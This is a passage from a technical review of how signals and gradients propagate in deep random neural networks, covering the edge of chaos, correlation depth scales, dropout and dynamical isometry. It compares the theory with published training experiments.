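while Θ_ab approaches the finite value q*c*/(1 − χ_c*). In the erf network with σ_w² = 2.0, Θ_aa is about 8,300 after 50 layers and Θ_ab is heading for 4.5. For 1,000 training examples, this gives a condition number of about 1.5 at 50 layers and 1.0004 at 100. In this limit, making a chaotic network deeper makes its training data easier to fit.

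This works only if the learning rate falls quickly enough with depth. The largest eigenvalue grows like χ_1^L, so the highest stable rate in this erf network is about 1.8 million times lower at 200 layers than at 100. On the edge of chaos, the highest stable rate only halves, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that the best rate there is inversely proportional to depth.

Predictions on new inputs fade for two reasons. First, the kernel entries between new and training inputs stay finite, and the mean predictor divides them by the growing Θ_aa, which gives a factor of about 1/χ_1^L. Second, these entries become the same for all pairs. Their common part cancels when the labels are balanced, and only the differences between them, which shrink like L χ_c*^L, carry information about the new input. The product is L (χ_c*/χ_1)^L, and without the slowly varying factor L its depth scale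 is

ξ_* = −1/ln(χ_c*/χ_1), or equivalently 1/ξ_* = 1/ξ_c + 1/|ξ_∇|.

ξ_* is therefore shorter than both ξ_c and |ξ_∇|, and close to the edge, where those two are nearly equal, it is about half of either. In the erf example it rises from 4.1 layers at σ_w² = 2.0 to about 15 at σ_w² = 1.5. At σ_w² = 2.0, the original rule L ≲ 6ξ_c allows 61 layers. By that depth L (χ_c*/χ_1)^L has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so a network well within the rule may be useless on new data.

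The formula assumes centred labels and inputs of equal size. Without these assumptions, Xiao and colleagues find an extra term that decays more slowly, at a rate governed by χ_1 alone. This term is the same for every new input, so it does not help to classify them. The formula also describes typical pairs of inputs. A new image almost identical to a training image stays highly correlated with it for many layers, so a chaotic network may still label it correctly at a depth where it fails on everything else.

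ξ_c on its own still describes a different way of learning. Xiao and colleagues also made predictions by Bayesian inference, treating the random network as a prior over functions. This uses only the covariances q*c and no gradients, so nothing grows like χ_1^L. In the chaotic phase its predictions fade over ξ_c, which is 10.2 layers in the example, and in deep networks it classified new images better than the neural tangent kernel did.

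### At the edge of chaos

On the edge, χ_1 is 1, so each layer adds q* to Θ_aa, which reaches L q* after L layers. For two different inputs, the gap 1 − c falls like 1/L and the slope of the correlation map is about 1 − 2/L. If Θ_ab grows as αL, one more layer must add α. The recursion gives this increase as q* − 2α, so α = q*/3.

The off-diagonal entries are therefore a third of the diagonal ones, and the condition number tends to (m + 2)/2 however deep the network is. For 1,000 examples that is 501, much worse than in the chaotic phase but no obstacle to training. Predictions on new inputs fade only in proportion to 1/L, so doubling the depth halves them. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why convolutional networks with thousands of layers can still generalise when they start on the edge. (A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.)

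### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xiao and colleagues used SGD with batches of 256 images to train convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, over a grid of 20 weight variances by 20 depths. By their calculation, such a network has essentially the same kernel as a fully connected one at large depth if its last layer reads every image position separately.

Unlike the earlier experiments, this one used a separate learning rate for each network, set to a tenth of the theoretical maximum. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but about 10% on new ones, which is what guessing among ten classes achieves. ξ_* described where accuracy on new images was lost in this phase. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as depth increased, and −1/ln χ_1 described where this happened. A similar grid of experiments used fully connected networks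 and 16,000 training images.

Xiao and colleagues define the maximum learning rate as 2/λ_max, but report that networks with 10 layers became untrainable only above twice their theoretical rate, "as predicted". One of these statements must be off by a factor of 2. The discrepancy does not affect how the rate depends on depth and weight variance, which is what matters here.

A second comparison tested a less obvious prediction, about pooling. Many image classifiers pool by averaging over all positions before the last layer, which is generally expected to improve accuracy. According to the theory, averaging over d positions makes the condition number d times larger in the ordered phase and the predictions on new inputs d times larger in the chaotic phase. Pooling should therefore help chaotic networks and hurt ordered ones over a certain range of depths. Xiao and colleagues computed the accuracy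 of infinitely wide networks directly from the kernel and found a range of depths in the ordered phase where networks without pooling did much better. This supports the formulas, but the calculation assumes a constant kernel, so it can't show whether real networks have one.

### Earlier evidence from very small learning rates

Xiao and colleagues credit Philipp and colleagues with showing in 2017 that deep tanh networks could train after the correlations had converged, but did not generalise. The 2017 experiments support only the claim about training, because they measured training error and did not use the CIFAR-10 test images.

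Of the plain 51-layer networks with ordinary Gaussian weights, the two with the lowest training errors were chaotic. The first was a tanh network with layer normalisation, which rescales the values within each layer. The other used SELU, an activation function designed to keep the signal size steady. With a separate step size for each layer, they misclassified 1.9% and 0.2% of the training images respectively. With a single step size, the errors were 17.5% and 1.8%. A tanh network without normalisation, which Philipp and colleagues place on the edge of chaos, misclassified at least 16% with either method.

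These chaotic networks were not extremely deep relative to their sensitivity. In the normalised tanh network, gradients grew 72-fold relative to the forward signal, which makes it about 8.6 gradient depth scales deep. Huang and colleagues' limit is 12|ξ_∇|, so the network's success is consistent with their rule.

Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, did measure accuracy on new data. For each of three datasets, they generated 250 random fully connected architectures with different depths, activation functions and weight scales. They calculated each network's nonlinearity coefficient, which compares how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input with how much the output varies over the dataset. It is 1 for a linear network and very large for a deep chaotic one. They trained each network with 40 learning rates in 64-bit arithmetic and kept the best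 result.

The networks with the lowest error on new data started with a coefficient between about 1 and 3, and the achievable error rose as the coefficient moved away from this range. Philipp and Carbonell then retrained all 250 networks for one of the datasets to minimise training error. Several with a very high coefficient reached zero or nearly zero training error, and one of them needed a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Very small changes to the test inputs increased the error of most networks with a high coefficient.

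Philipp and Carbonell also found networks that could neither fit the training data nor generalise. The outputs of these networks were more than 1,000 times larger than their variation between inputs. A plain ordered network reaches this state when the gap 1 − c is about 10⁻⁶, which takes roughly 13ξ_c layers if two inputs start with a correlation of 0.6. Philipp and Carbonell conclude that such a bias always ruins both training and generalisation. Philipp's later success with strongly ordered networks suggests that this is not always true, but it required changes to the training method.

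### Why chaotic networks failed in 2016

If chaotic networks can fit their training data at any depth, the deep ones in the 2016 charts probably failed to do so because the SGD learning rate was too high. Schoenholz and colleagues set the rate without regard to the weight variance and lowered it only tenfold for the deepest networks. In the erf network with σ_w² = 2.0, the highest stable rate falls by a factor of ten every 16 layers, so a tenfold reduction makes up for only 16 extra layers. Philipp reports that the researchers confirmed they had not tried rates as small as chaotic networks need.

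RMSProp does not avoid the problem, because it leaves the early layers of a chaotic network with steps that are too large.

A fixed learning rate would also explain why Huang and colleagues found that the trainable depth follows |ξ_∇| on the chaotic side, since the highest stable rate there falls with depth as χ_1^(−L). The chaotic half of the 2016 boundary would then mark the depth at which a particular learning rate becomes too large, and loss of similarity between inputs would contribute little. On the ordered side, the highest stable rate hardly changes with depth, so a better choice of rate could not have made those networks trainable.

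Numerical precision limits how far the learning rate can be reduced in practice. Over 200 layers of the chaotic erf network, the gradient in the first layer grows about 1.8 million times, while the stable learning rate has to fall by a factor of about 3 × 10¹². The weight changes in that layer therefore become about 1.8 million times smaller, which is close to the smallest relative change that single-precision numbers can represent. Philipp and Carbonell credit their 64-bit arithmetic and their search over learning rates for letting them train networks that earlier studies had described as untrainable.

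### When the kernel does not stay fixed

All these formulas assume that the neural tangent kernel keeps its initial value throughout training. Xiao and colleagues point out that this often fails in real networks, for example because they are too narrow or the learning rate is too high. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) compared the theory with trained networks and found that chaotic networks match it only if their depth is a tiny fraction of their width. The theory explains why shallow, wide chaotic networks generalise poorly, but its prediction that chaotic networks can be trained at any depth is less reliable at ordinary widths.

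If the kernel changes during training, a chaotic network could in principle become less sensitive and begin to respond similarly to similar inputs. Philipp and Carbonell found that the nonlinearity coefficient fell during training in the vast majority of their networks. Where it was very large at the start, though, it was still very large at the end, and the error on new data stayed close to that of random guessing.

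## Networks with dropout

In experiments on plain networks, it is hard to separate the effect of lost similarity between inputs from that of vanishing or exploding gradients. In the ordered phase, ξ_c equals the gradient depth scale |ξ_∇|, and in the chaotic phase an unsuitable learning rate can explain why deep networks fail. Dropout makes it possible to separate the two effects, because at one choice of weight variance gradients keep a steady size through any number of layers, while ξ_c stays finite for every choice of weight and bias variances. If deep networks still fail to train at that weight variance, the size of their gradients is not the reason.

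### Why two copies of one input drift apart

Dropout is a method for reducing overfitting that switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Each neuron stays on with probability ρ, the keep probability, and the network divides the outputs of the remaining neurons by ρ to leave the average input to the next layer unchanged. Schoenholz and colleagues call ρ the "dropout rate", although at ρ = 0.99 the network drops only 1% of its neurons. They also write that correlations fall as the dropout rate increases, which is true only if the rate means the fraction of neurons dropped, 1 − ρ.

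Dropout multiplies each neuron's output by a random factor, which is 1/ρ with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. The mean square of this factor is ρ × 1/ρ² = 1/ρ, so the signal size changes from layer to layer as

q → (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

For a single input, dropout therefore acts like a larger weight variance. Two inputs normally lose different neurons, so their random factors are independent and the product of the factors averages 1. The covariance of the two signals then follows the same formula as without dropout, and the correlation map is

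c → ( σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b² ) / q*,

where q* is now the fixed point of the signal-size map with dropout.

Suppose the two inputs are copies of the same image, so that c = 1. The numerator is then σ_w² E[φ²] + σ_b², which is smaller than q* because it lacks the factor 1/ρ. In the next layer the correlation is 1 − h, with

h = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²] / q*.

h is positive for any ρ below 1, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. The copies would stay identical only if dropout removed the same neurons from both.

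Schoenholz and colleagues concluded that dropout should keep ξ_c from diverging, and the shape of the correlation map proves this. As Fernandez Sarmiento notes, the map is a power series in c with no negative coefficients, so it is convex between 0 and 1. If its slope at the fixed point c* were 1 or more, its value at c = 1 would be at least 1, but that value is 1 − h. The slope is therefore below 1, and ξ_c is finite for every ρ below 1, whatever the weight and bias variances.

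### Steady gradients with a finite depth scale

Backpropagation runs through the same reduced set of neurons, so the error signals pick up the same random factors. If the backward weights are fresh draws, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by

χ_1 = (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ′(√q* z)²],

and the covariance of two inputs' gradients by χ_c* = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)]. Without dropout, χ_1 is also the slope of the correlation map at c = 1. With dropout that slope is ρχ_1, so in this section χ_1 refers only to gradients.

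The table gives the depth scales, in layers, for the erf network with σ_b² = 0.05 when it drops 1% of its neurons.

| σ_w² | χ_1 | ξ_c without dropout | ξ_c at ρ = 0.99 | \|ξ_∇\| at ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.872 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 1.362 | 1 | about 250 | 13.8 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1.039 | 32 | 13.0 | 26 |
| 2.0 | 1.159 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 6.8 |

Far from the edge of chaos, dropping 1% of the neurons has little effect on the depth scale ξ_c. At σ_w² = 1.362, where gradients are steady, dropping 1% shortens ξ_c from about 250 layers to 13.8. With gradients held steady in the same way, ξ_c is 9.9 layers when 2% of the neurons are dropped (ρ = 0.98) and 5.8 when 6% are dropped (ρ = 0.94).

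At ρ = 0.99 and σ_w² = 1.362, the correlation settles at c* = 0.79, both for two different images and for two passes of the same image. Deep in the network, one pass of a handwritten 7 is no more similar to another pass of the same 7 than to a pass of a 3. This should also prevent chaotic networks from fitting their training data by memorisation. Without dropout, a chaotic network can learn which label goes with each output because the same image always gives the same output, but dropout changes that output at every step.

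Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues worked out the theory for ReLU in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018). With no biases, the signal size stays steady if σ_w² = 2ρ, and ξ_c then depends only on ρ. It is 2.3 layers when the network drops 10% of its neurons and 0.8 when it drops half. They conclude that gradients at this setting are multiplied by ρ at each layer and so vanish, and they suggest making each layer wider than the last to compensate. But their backward recursion leaves out the dropout factors, which contribute a factor of 1/ρ per layer. Including them makes χ_1 equal to 1, so ReLU gradients are steady too.

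### Training runs with dropout

Schoenholz and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment at ρ = 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. Even at ρ = 0.99, the greatest trainable depth was about 100 layers. They report that ξ_c accurately predicted the trainable region for all three values. In the erf network, which behaves much like their tanh networks, 6ξ_c with steady gradients is 83, 60 and 35 layers, respectively.

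Very deep networks failed to train even near χ_1 = 1, where |ξ_∇| is infinite, so neither vanishing nor exploding gradients can explain the failures there. This is the strongest evidence from the 2016 experiments that losing the similarity between inputs can prevent training by itself.

Results from networks with dropout are weaker evidence about networks without it, because dropout also adds noise. In an ordered network without dropout, the remaining difference between two images is tiny but the same at every step, so gradient descent can slowly learn from it. With dropout, random differences that change at every step can hide this difference. The same multiple of ξ_c may therefore be a stricter limit with dropout than without it.

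Pretorius and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with σ_w² = 2ρ and ρ from 0.1 to 1. They found that 6ξ_c marked the depth at which the loss on held-out images became poor, but it matched the training loss less well, so in these networks ξ_c was a better guide to generalisation than to trainability.

Huang and colleagues ran four sets of dropout experiments, with ρ between 0.95 and 0.99 and between 3,000 and 10,000 training steps. Their rule for networks without dropout was L ≤ 12|ξ_∇|. With dropout they needed both depth scales:

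L ≤ min(12|ξ_∇|, 12ξ_c).

The depth limit was 12ξ_c at small weight variances and 12|ξ_∇| at large ones. The formulas explain why. χ_c* is never larger than ρχ_1, so ξ_c is the shorter scale wherever gradients vanish. It stays shorter into part of the region where gradients explode, until |ξ_∇| falls below it, which happens between σ_w² = 1.5 and 2.0 in the erf network with ρ = 0.99. The |ξ_∇| part of the rule has the same weakness as before, because a learning rate too high for exploding gradients would produce a similar boundary.

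Huang and colleagues also repeated their learning-rate experiment at χ_1 = 1 with dropout. The best rate is inversely proportional to depth without dropout, but with dropout it did not depend on depth up to 120 layers at ρ = 0.99 and 55 layers at ρ = 0.98. Much deeper networks departed from this pattern. Doubling the dropped fraction roughly halved the range of depths, whereas ξ_c in the erf network falls only from 13.8 to 9.9. They tested few depths beyond these ranges, so the comparison is rough.

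### Do the gradients of two inputs stay related?

In the fresh-draw calculation, the covariance of two inputs' gradients shrinks by a factor of χ_c* per layer, even where the size of the gradients is steady. Huang and colleagues tested this on random 200-layer networks, using ordinary backpropagation. Their formula for linear networks accounts for the reuse of the forward weights, but with dropout it matched the measured covariance only in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the covariance changed by a factor of χ_1 per layer, as the squared gradient does. They saw the same pattern in ReLU, tanh and hard tanh networks and conjectured that it holds for dropout networks in general.

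Finite width could produce this result even if the fresh-draw calculation is right. For the linear networks, Huang and colleagues averaged the product of the two gradients over all the weights in a layer and took the absolute value. With N neurons per layer, this value would be roughly 1/√N of the squared gradient by chance, even if the two gradients were unrelated. Once the true covariance is smaller than that, the measurement mostly reflects the chance value, which grows or shrinks with χ_1. In a linear network with σ_w² = 0.5, ρ = 0.7 and 500 neurons per layer, this happens after only about nine layers. They found the same behaviour at several widths, but greater width only increases the depth at which the chance value exceeds the true covariance.

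For the other activation functions, the measurements use the average absolute value of the products because the ordinary average varied too much. Positive and negative products then cannot cancel, so the result reflects the size of the two gradients and would follow χ_1 whether or not the gradients agree. These measurements therefore do not show that agreement between gradients lasts longer than ξ_c predicts.

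### A randomised trial within the depth limit

If dropout keeps networks shallow, it may not matter whether they start exactly at the critical weight variance. Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*, using a method borrowed from medical trials. They drew 1,120 network designs at random, varying the dataset, depth, width, dropped fraction, batch size, optimiser, momentum and learning rate. They trained each design from 11 initial weight variances, for a total of 12,320 ReLU networks.

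They kept every depth within 6ξ_c. By their formula, this allows at most 13 layers when the network drops 10% of its neurons, 7 when it drops 30% and 4 when it drops half. Networks without dropout had up to 20 layers. They tested 11 initial weight variances, including the critical value, σ_w² = 2ρ. Eight others were spread around it, from very close to zero up to about twice the critical value. The last two were so large that the signal came near the largest number the computer could represent. In a network of four or five layers, this takes a weight variance more than ten million times the critical value.

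Pretorius and colleagues compared accuracy on the training data after 100 epochs and the best accuracy on new data within 500 epochs. The two largest starts did worse than the critical start on both measures, by 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations, and the start closest to zero did worse by about 0.25. The other seven differed from the critical start by at most 0.07 standard deviations. Some of these differences were statistically significant because the trial was large enough to detect very small effects.

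The standard deviation here covers all the designs, from easy MNIST tasks to the hundred-class CIFAR-100, so it is probably large, and 0.07 of it could still be a percentage point or two of accuracy. Even so, the trial is good evidence that the exact initialization matters little within the predicted depth limit. It is not evidence for the limit itself, because Pretorius and colleagues trained no network deeper than 6ξ_c. They also describe the factor of 6 as ad hoc and unexplained.

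### How the depth scale depends on the amount of dropout

Fernandez Sarmiento calculated how ξ_c grows as the dropped fraction becomes small. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, let m = 1 − c be the gap between the correlation and 1. Near c = 1, each layer changes it as

m → h + (1 + t) m − (g/2) m²,

where 1 + t is the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 and g is its second derivative there. Solving for the fixed point and taking the slope of the map there gives

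ξ_c ≈ 1/√(t² + 2gh).

Without dropout, h is zero and ξ_c goes to infinity as t goes to zero. With dropout, the longest possible ξ_c is about 1/√(2gh). For small amounts of dropout, h is proportional to the fraction of neurons dropped, so making ξ_c ten times longer requires dropping a hundredth as many neurons. In the erf network with ρ = 0.99 and steady gradients, the approximation gives 12.5 layers, while the exact value is 13.8.

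For activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, ξ_c grows only as h^(−1/3), so making it ten times longer requires dropping a thousandth as many neurons. When two signals are almost identical, a few neurons receive them on opposite sides of zero, so ReLU passes one and blocks the other. The fraction of such neurons is proportional to √m, and each contributes a squared difference proportional to m. Together they add a term proportional to m^(3/2), which outweighs m² when m is small. This slows the growth of ξ_c. At ρ = 0.99 and σ_w² = 2ρ, ξ_c is 6.2 layers for ReLU, less than half the value for erf.

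Fernandez Sarmiento checked both laws by iterating the infinite-width maps. The fitted exponents were −0.47 for tanh and −0.35 for ReLU, close to the predicted −1/2 and −1/3. Like the original check of ξ_c, this tests the approximation to the maps but not whether trained networks follow the laws.

### Which layers should have dropout?

Because the decay depends on √h, the effective depth scale depends on how a network distributes dropout over its layers. For smooth activation functions with t = 0, the average decay rate is proportional to the average of √h. This average is √0.1 = 0.316 if every layer drops 10%, and 0.224 if half of the layers drop 20% and the rest drop nothing. The second schedule therefore has an effective depth scale 1.4 times as long for the same total dropout. An even distribution gives the shortest effective depth scale for a given total, and the same holds for ReLU.

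This calculation does not determine which layers should have dropout. Fernandez Sarmiento recommends those nearest the input, because dropping a neuron there disturbs more of the later layers and so regularises more of the network. This argument is a heuristic. It adds up the disturbance over all later layers, whereas counting only the disturbance at the output would favour dropout in the last layers.

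The experiments support early placement. Fernandez Sarmiento trained ReLU networks with six hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied 20% dropout to three consecutive layers. Moving this block from the first three layers to the last three lowered accuracy on new images from 43.1% to 39.5%. In another set of runs, all with an average dropout of 10% except the last:

| Dropout | Effective depth scale (layers) | Final accuracy on new images |
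|---|---|---|
| 20% in the first half | 5.1 | 42.7% |
| 10% everywhere | 3.2 | 41.8% |
| 20% in the second half | 5.1 | 39.6% |
| none | infinite | 38.3% |

The depth scale does not predict this order. The first and third schedules have the same depth scale but differ by three percentage points, and the network with an infinite depth scale did worst. All these networks were less than two effective depth scales deep, so overfitting probably mattered more than how far similarity between inputs could propagate. On other data, the benefit of early dropout was mostly smaller. For a network trained on financial time series, early dropout reduced the final loss but lowered final accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

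Xiao and colleagues found that a single dropout layer just before the output adds a constant to the diagonal of the neural tangent kernel, which can keep the condition number finite in the ordered phase however deep the network is. The differences between kernel entries that distinguish one input from another still shrink with depth. Because the constant does not shrink with them, the paper's formula for predictions implies that such a network should lose its ability to generalise as it gets deeper.

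Fernandez Sarmiento also measured how training changes the correlations between images in ReLU networks with 12 hidden layers. Before training, the correlations followed the mean-field map. With 0.1% dropout, 35 epochs of training lowered the average correlation in the last hidden layer from 0.90 to 0.76, whereas the map's fixed point is 0.98. Training would have to separate the images in this way to overcome the depth limit in a network that starts out too deep. But ξ_c is about 14 layers for this amount of dropout, so these networks were already shallow enough to learn.

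## Very deep networks at the edge of chaos

On the edge of chaos, ξ_c is infinite, so it sets no limit on depth. Inputs still become more alike from layer to layer, though much more slowly. Gradients can also keep a steady average size and still be nearly useless in most directions. How much either effect matters depends on where along the edge the network is initialized.

### Similarity decays as a power of depth

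Let ε = 1 − c be the gap between the correlation of two inputs and 1. On the edge χ_1 is 1, so the earlier expansion of the correlation map near c = 1 reduces to

ε → ε − κε².

Here κ is the constant from that expansion, not the condition number of a kernel. To leading order, the reciprocal of ε − κε² is 1/ε + κ, so each layer adds κ to 1/ε. After L layers,

ε_L = ε_0/(1 + κε_0L).

Once κε_0L is much larger than 1, the gap is close to 1/(κL), whatever its initial value. In the erf network with σ_b² = 0.05, κ is 0.174 at the edge of chaos. Two pairs of inputs with initial gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 have gaps of about 0.027 and 0.025 after 200 layers. Each gap shrinks as 1/L, but the difference between the gaps that shows which pair started out more alike shrinks as 1/L².

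Each point on the edge therefore still has a characteristic number of layers. The gap halves after 1/(κε_0) layers, which is only 14 layers for the pair that starts at 0.4. The decay then slows, whereas in the ordered phase it continues at the same rate.

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, calculated the constant for smooth activation functions:

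κ = q* E[φ″(√q* z)²] / (2 E[φ′(√q* z)²]).

κ is half the second derivative of the correlation map at c = 1, with σ_w² replaced by its value on the edge, 1/E[φ′²]. It measures how strongly the activation function bends over the range of pre-activations it receives. As the bias variance goes to zero along the tanh edge, so does q*. The pre-activations then stay within the nearly straight middle part of tanh, and κ falls as 2q*².

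ReLU has a single critical point, (σ_w², σ_b²) = (2, 0). There each layer leaves the signal size unchanged, so every input keeps its own. Any bias variance would make the signal grow without limit. The kink at zero adds a term proportional to ε^(3/2), as it did with dropout:

ε → ε − (2√2/3π) ε^(3/2).

Hayou and colleagues proved that the gap then approaches 9π²/(2L²), or about 44/L². The gap therefore shrinks faster with ReLU than with a smooth function. The table gives the approximate gap for a pair that starts at 0.4.

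| Layers | ReLU | erf, σ_b² = 0.05 | tanh, σ_b² = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0006 | 0.07 |

Hayou and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons for 100 epochs. When the networks started at the edge of chaos, accuracy on new MNIST images was 97.2% with tanh, 93.6% with ReLU and 97.6% with ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After only ten epochs, the gap between tanh and ReLU was larger, at 89.8% versus 66.8%. These results fit the slower decay for smooth functions, although gradients are also less even in ReLU networks.

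All three types of network stayed at about 10% when they started with both variances equal to 1, which is in the ordered phase. This comparison doesn't show, as Hayou and colleagues conclude, that deep networks can be trained only if they start on the edge, because the point they tested is very far from it. For ReLU, ξ_c is 1.4 layers at that point, so a 200-layer network is about 140ξ_c deep, well beyond any of the proposed limits.

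They also propose a rule for choosing a point on the edge, which is to set the bias variance so that 1/κ is about equal to the depth. A gap of 0.4 then shrinks only to about 0.29 over the whole network. For tanh networks on MNIST, they compared the rule with a search over bias variances:

| Layers | σ_b² from the rule | Best σ_b² in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0050 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 |
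| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

The paper's table lists the middle depth as 50 layers, but its text gives 100, which fits the rule's value much better. The rule predicts the trend correctly, since deeper networks did best with smaller bias variances. Reshaping the activation function can also keep κ small, and Caesar derives a rule for the operating point that accounts for finite width.

### A steady average can hide very uneven gradients

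The input-output Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. It turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes relative to the sphere's radius. Backpropagation multiplies error signals by the transpose of J, which has the same singular values.

The mean squared singular value of J is χ_1^L, which is 1 on the edge at any depth. The mean can be 1 even if a few singular values are very large and many are close to zero. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution. For a linear network with Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value grows as eL, where e ≈ 2.72. With 200 layers, the network stretches one direction by a factor of about 23 and shrinks many others almost to zero.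 The learning rate has to be low enough for the most stretched direction, so the network learns slowly along the rest.

A network has dynamical isometry if all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1. Backpropagation then approximately preserves the lengths of error signals and the angles between them. A linear network with orthogonal weight matrices has exact dynamical isometry at any depth, because the product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal and all its singular values are 1.

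In a nonlinear network, the derivatives φ′ also stretch some directions more than others. At infinite width there is a simple way to add up these effects. Take the relative variance of the squared singular values, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. Each layer adds 1 to it if the weights are Gaussian and nothing if they are orthogonal, plus the relative variance of φ′² across neurons. For 200 layers on the edge, this gives approximately:

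| Network | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.05 | 0.8 | 201 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 2 | 100 | 300 |
| ReLU | 200 | 400 |

Orthogonal weights only help much if the activation function is nearly linear over the range of inputs it receives. ReLU switches off half the neurons at any signal size, so Pennington and colleagues conclude that it can't achieve isometry with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. For tanh, moving along the edge towards (1, 0) makes q* small, so that almost all neurons have a slope near 1. Deeper networks need a smaller q*.

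They tested these three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with 200 layers of 400 neurons and both kinds of weights. They searched for the best learning rate in each case and averaged over 30 random starts. Orthogonal weights clearly helped the tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05 and made little difference to the other two, as the theory predicts. The orthogonal tanh network also learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. This held for SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam, and in the nearly linear tanh network the choice of weights mattered much more than the choice of optimiser.

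All these networks had χ_1 = 1, so average gradient size cannot explain the differences. But the experiments measured training speed, and some measured only the number of steps to reach 25% accuracy. A network whose Jacobian has widely spread singular values might still fit its training data eventually.

Pennington and colleagues found that a small but nonzero q* preserved isometry longest during training, and gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy on new images. The Jacobian is most even at the start when q* = 0, but the random network is then linear, and training has to make it nonlinear before it can compute anything more than a linear function.

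### The network with 10,000 layers

By 2018, image classifiers with hundreds of layers were common, but they relied on skip connections and batch normalisation. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) asked whether very deep networks need these components to train. They showed that convolutional networks have the same ordered and chaotic phases as fully connected ones, with the same edge between them. They repeated the 2016 experiment with convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers and reported that the trainable region agreed well with a curve at 6ξ_c.

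Plain tanh networks of up to 10,000 layers have been trained by initializing them on the edge of chaos with orthogonal weights. The deepest reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Networks of 1,250 and 10,000 layers needed about the same number of epochs.

Orthogonal weights were important for this result. In a comparison of 4,000-layer networks on MNIST, one with Gaussian weights of the same variance was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, even on its training images. With orthogonal weights, accuracy on new images passed 60% within one epoch and reached 95% after 10,000 steps. Both networks were on the edge of chaos, so this alone was not enough for fast learning.

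The weights also needed a special arrangement within each filter, the small grid of weights that a convolution uses. An ordinary random filter mixes neighbouring positions, and after many layers this blurs the differences between one part of an image and another. A spatial pattern then has its own depth scale,

ξ = −1/ln(λχ_c*),

where λ is the factor by which one round of mixing shrinks the pattern. Any pattern with λ below 1 has a finite depth scale even on the edge, and only spatially uniform patterns have λ = 1. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues therefore set every weight in a filter to zero except those at its centre, which form an orthogonal matrix. At the start, each position then passes through the network separately and nothing blurs.

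With orthogonal filters that mixed positions evenly, networks could still fit their CIFAR-10 training images, but test accuracy fell with depth. It was about 70% at 2,048 layers and barely better than a fully connected network's at 8,192. With Gaussian filters, test accuracy was already below 70% at 259 layers. Networks in the chaotic phase also fit their training data without doing well on new data.

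Increasing the depth to 10,000 layers did not improve accuracy. The networks shrank each image to 8 by 8 positions in the first few layers to save computation, which lowered the accuracy they could reach. A 50-layer network without this shrinking reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues found that accuracy on new images levels off after tens or hundreds of layers. They suggest that skip connections and normalisation both make training easier and define a better class of models.

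The result shows that plain networks with 10,000 layers can be trained, and it agrees with the compression formula. At a bias variance of 0.00002, the value used in the comparison with 6ξ_c, a gap of 0.4 shrinks only to about 0.07 over that depth. But the network had only 128 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width, so it was far outside the range where infinite-width theory is reliable.

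### At the very end of the edge

For tanh, the edge ends at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0), where q* is zero. This endpoint behaves differently from the rest of the edge, and Combette and colleagues use the term "critical point" only for it.

Without biases and with σ_w² = 1, a small signal size changes as q → q − 2q². This map has the same form as the one for the gap ε, so the signal size decays toward zero as q_0/(1 + 2q_0L), which approaches 1/(2L). As the signal shrinks, each layer bends it less than the layer before. Since κ is about 2q², it falls as 1/(2l²) with the layer number l. The total compression over infinitely many layers is therefore finite, and the correlation settles at a value that still depends on the two inputs.

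This exception to the steady compression elsewhere on the edge requires φ″(0) = 0, which holds for tanh and sine. For sine networks, Combette and colleagues calculated that the final correlation is close to the initial one if the inputs are not too large. Large inputs, or inputs of very different sizes, become less similar.

Gradients still shrink at this point. The mean of φ′² in layer l is about 1 − 2q, or 1 − 1/l, and the product over L layers falls as 1/L. If the signal size starts at 0.5, the mean squared singular value of the whole Jacobian is about 1/200 after 200 layers and 1/10,000 after 10,000. The gradient's size falls to about 1/14 and 1/100 at these depths, a mild decline compared with that in the ordered phase.

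Orthogonal weights cannot prevent this shrinking, because it comes from φ′, but they spread it more evenly than Gaussian weights do. The ratio of the spread of the squared singular values to their mean stays constant with orthogonal weights and grows as √L with Gaussian weights. Combette and colleagues confirmed both rates in random sine networks with 256 layers of 256 neurons.

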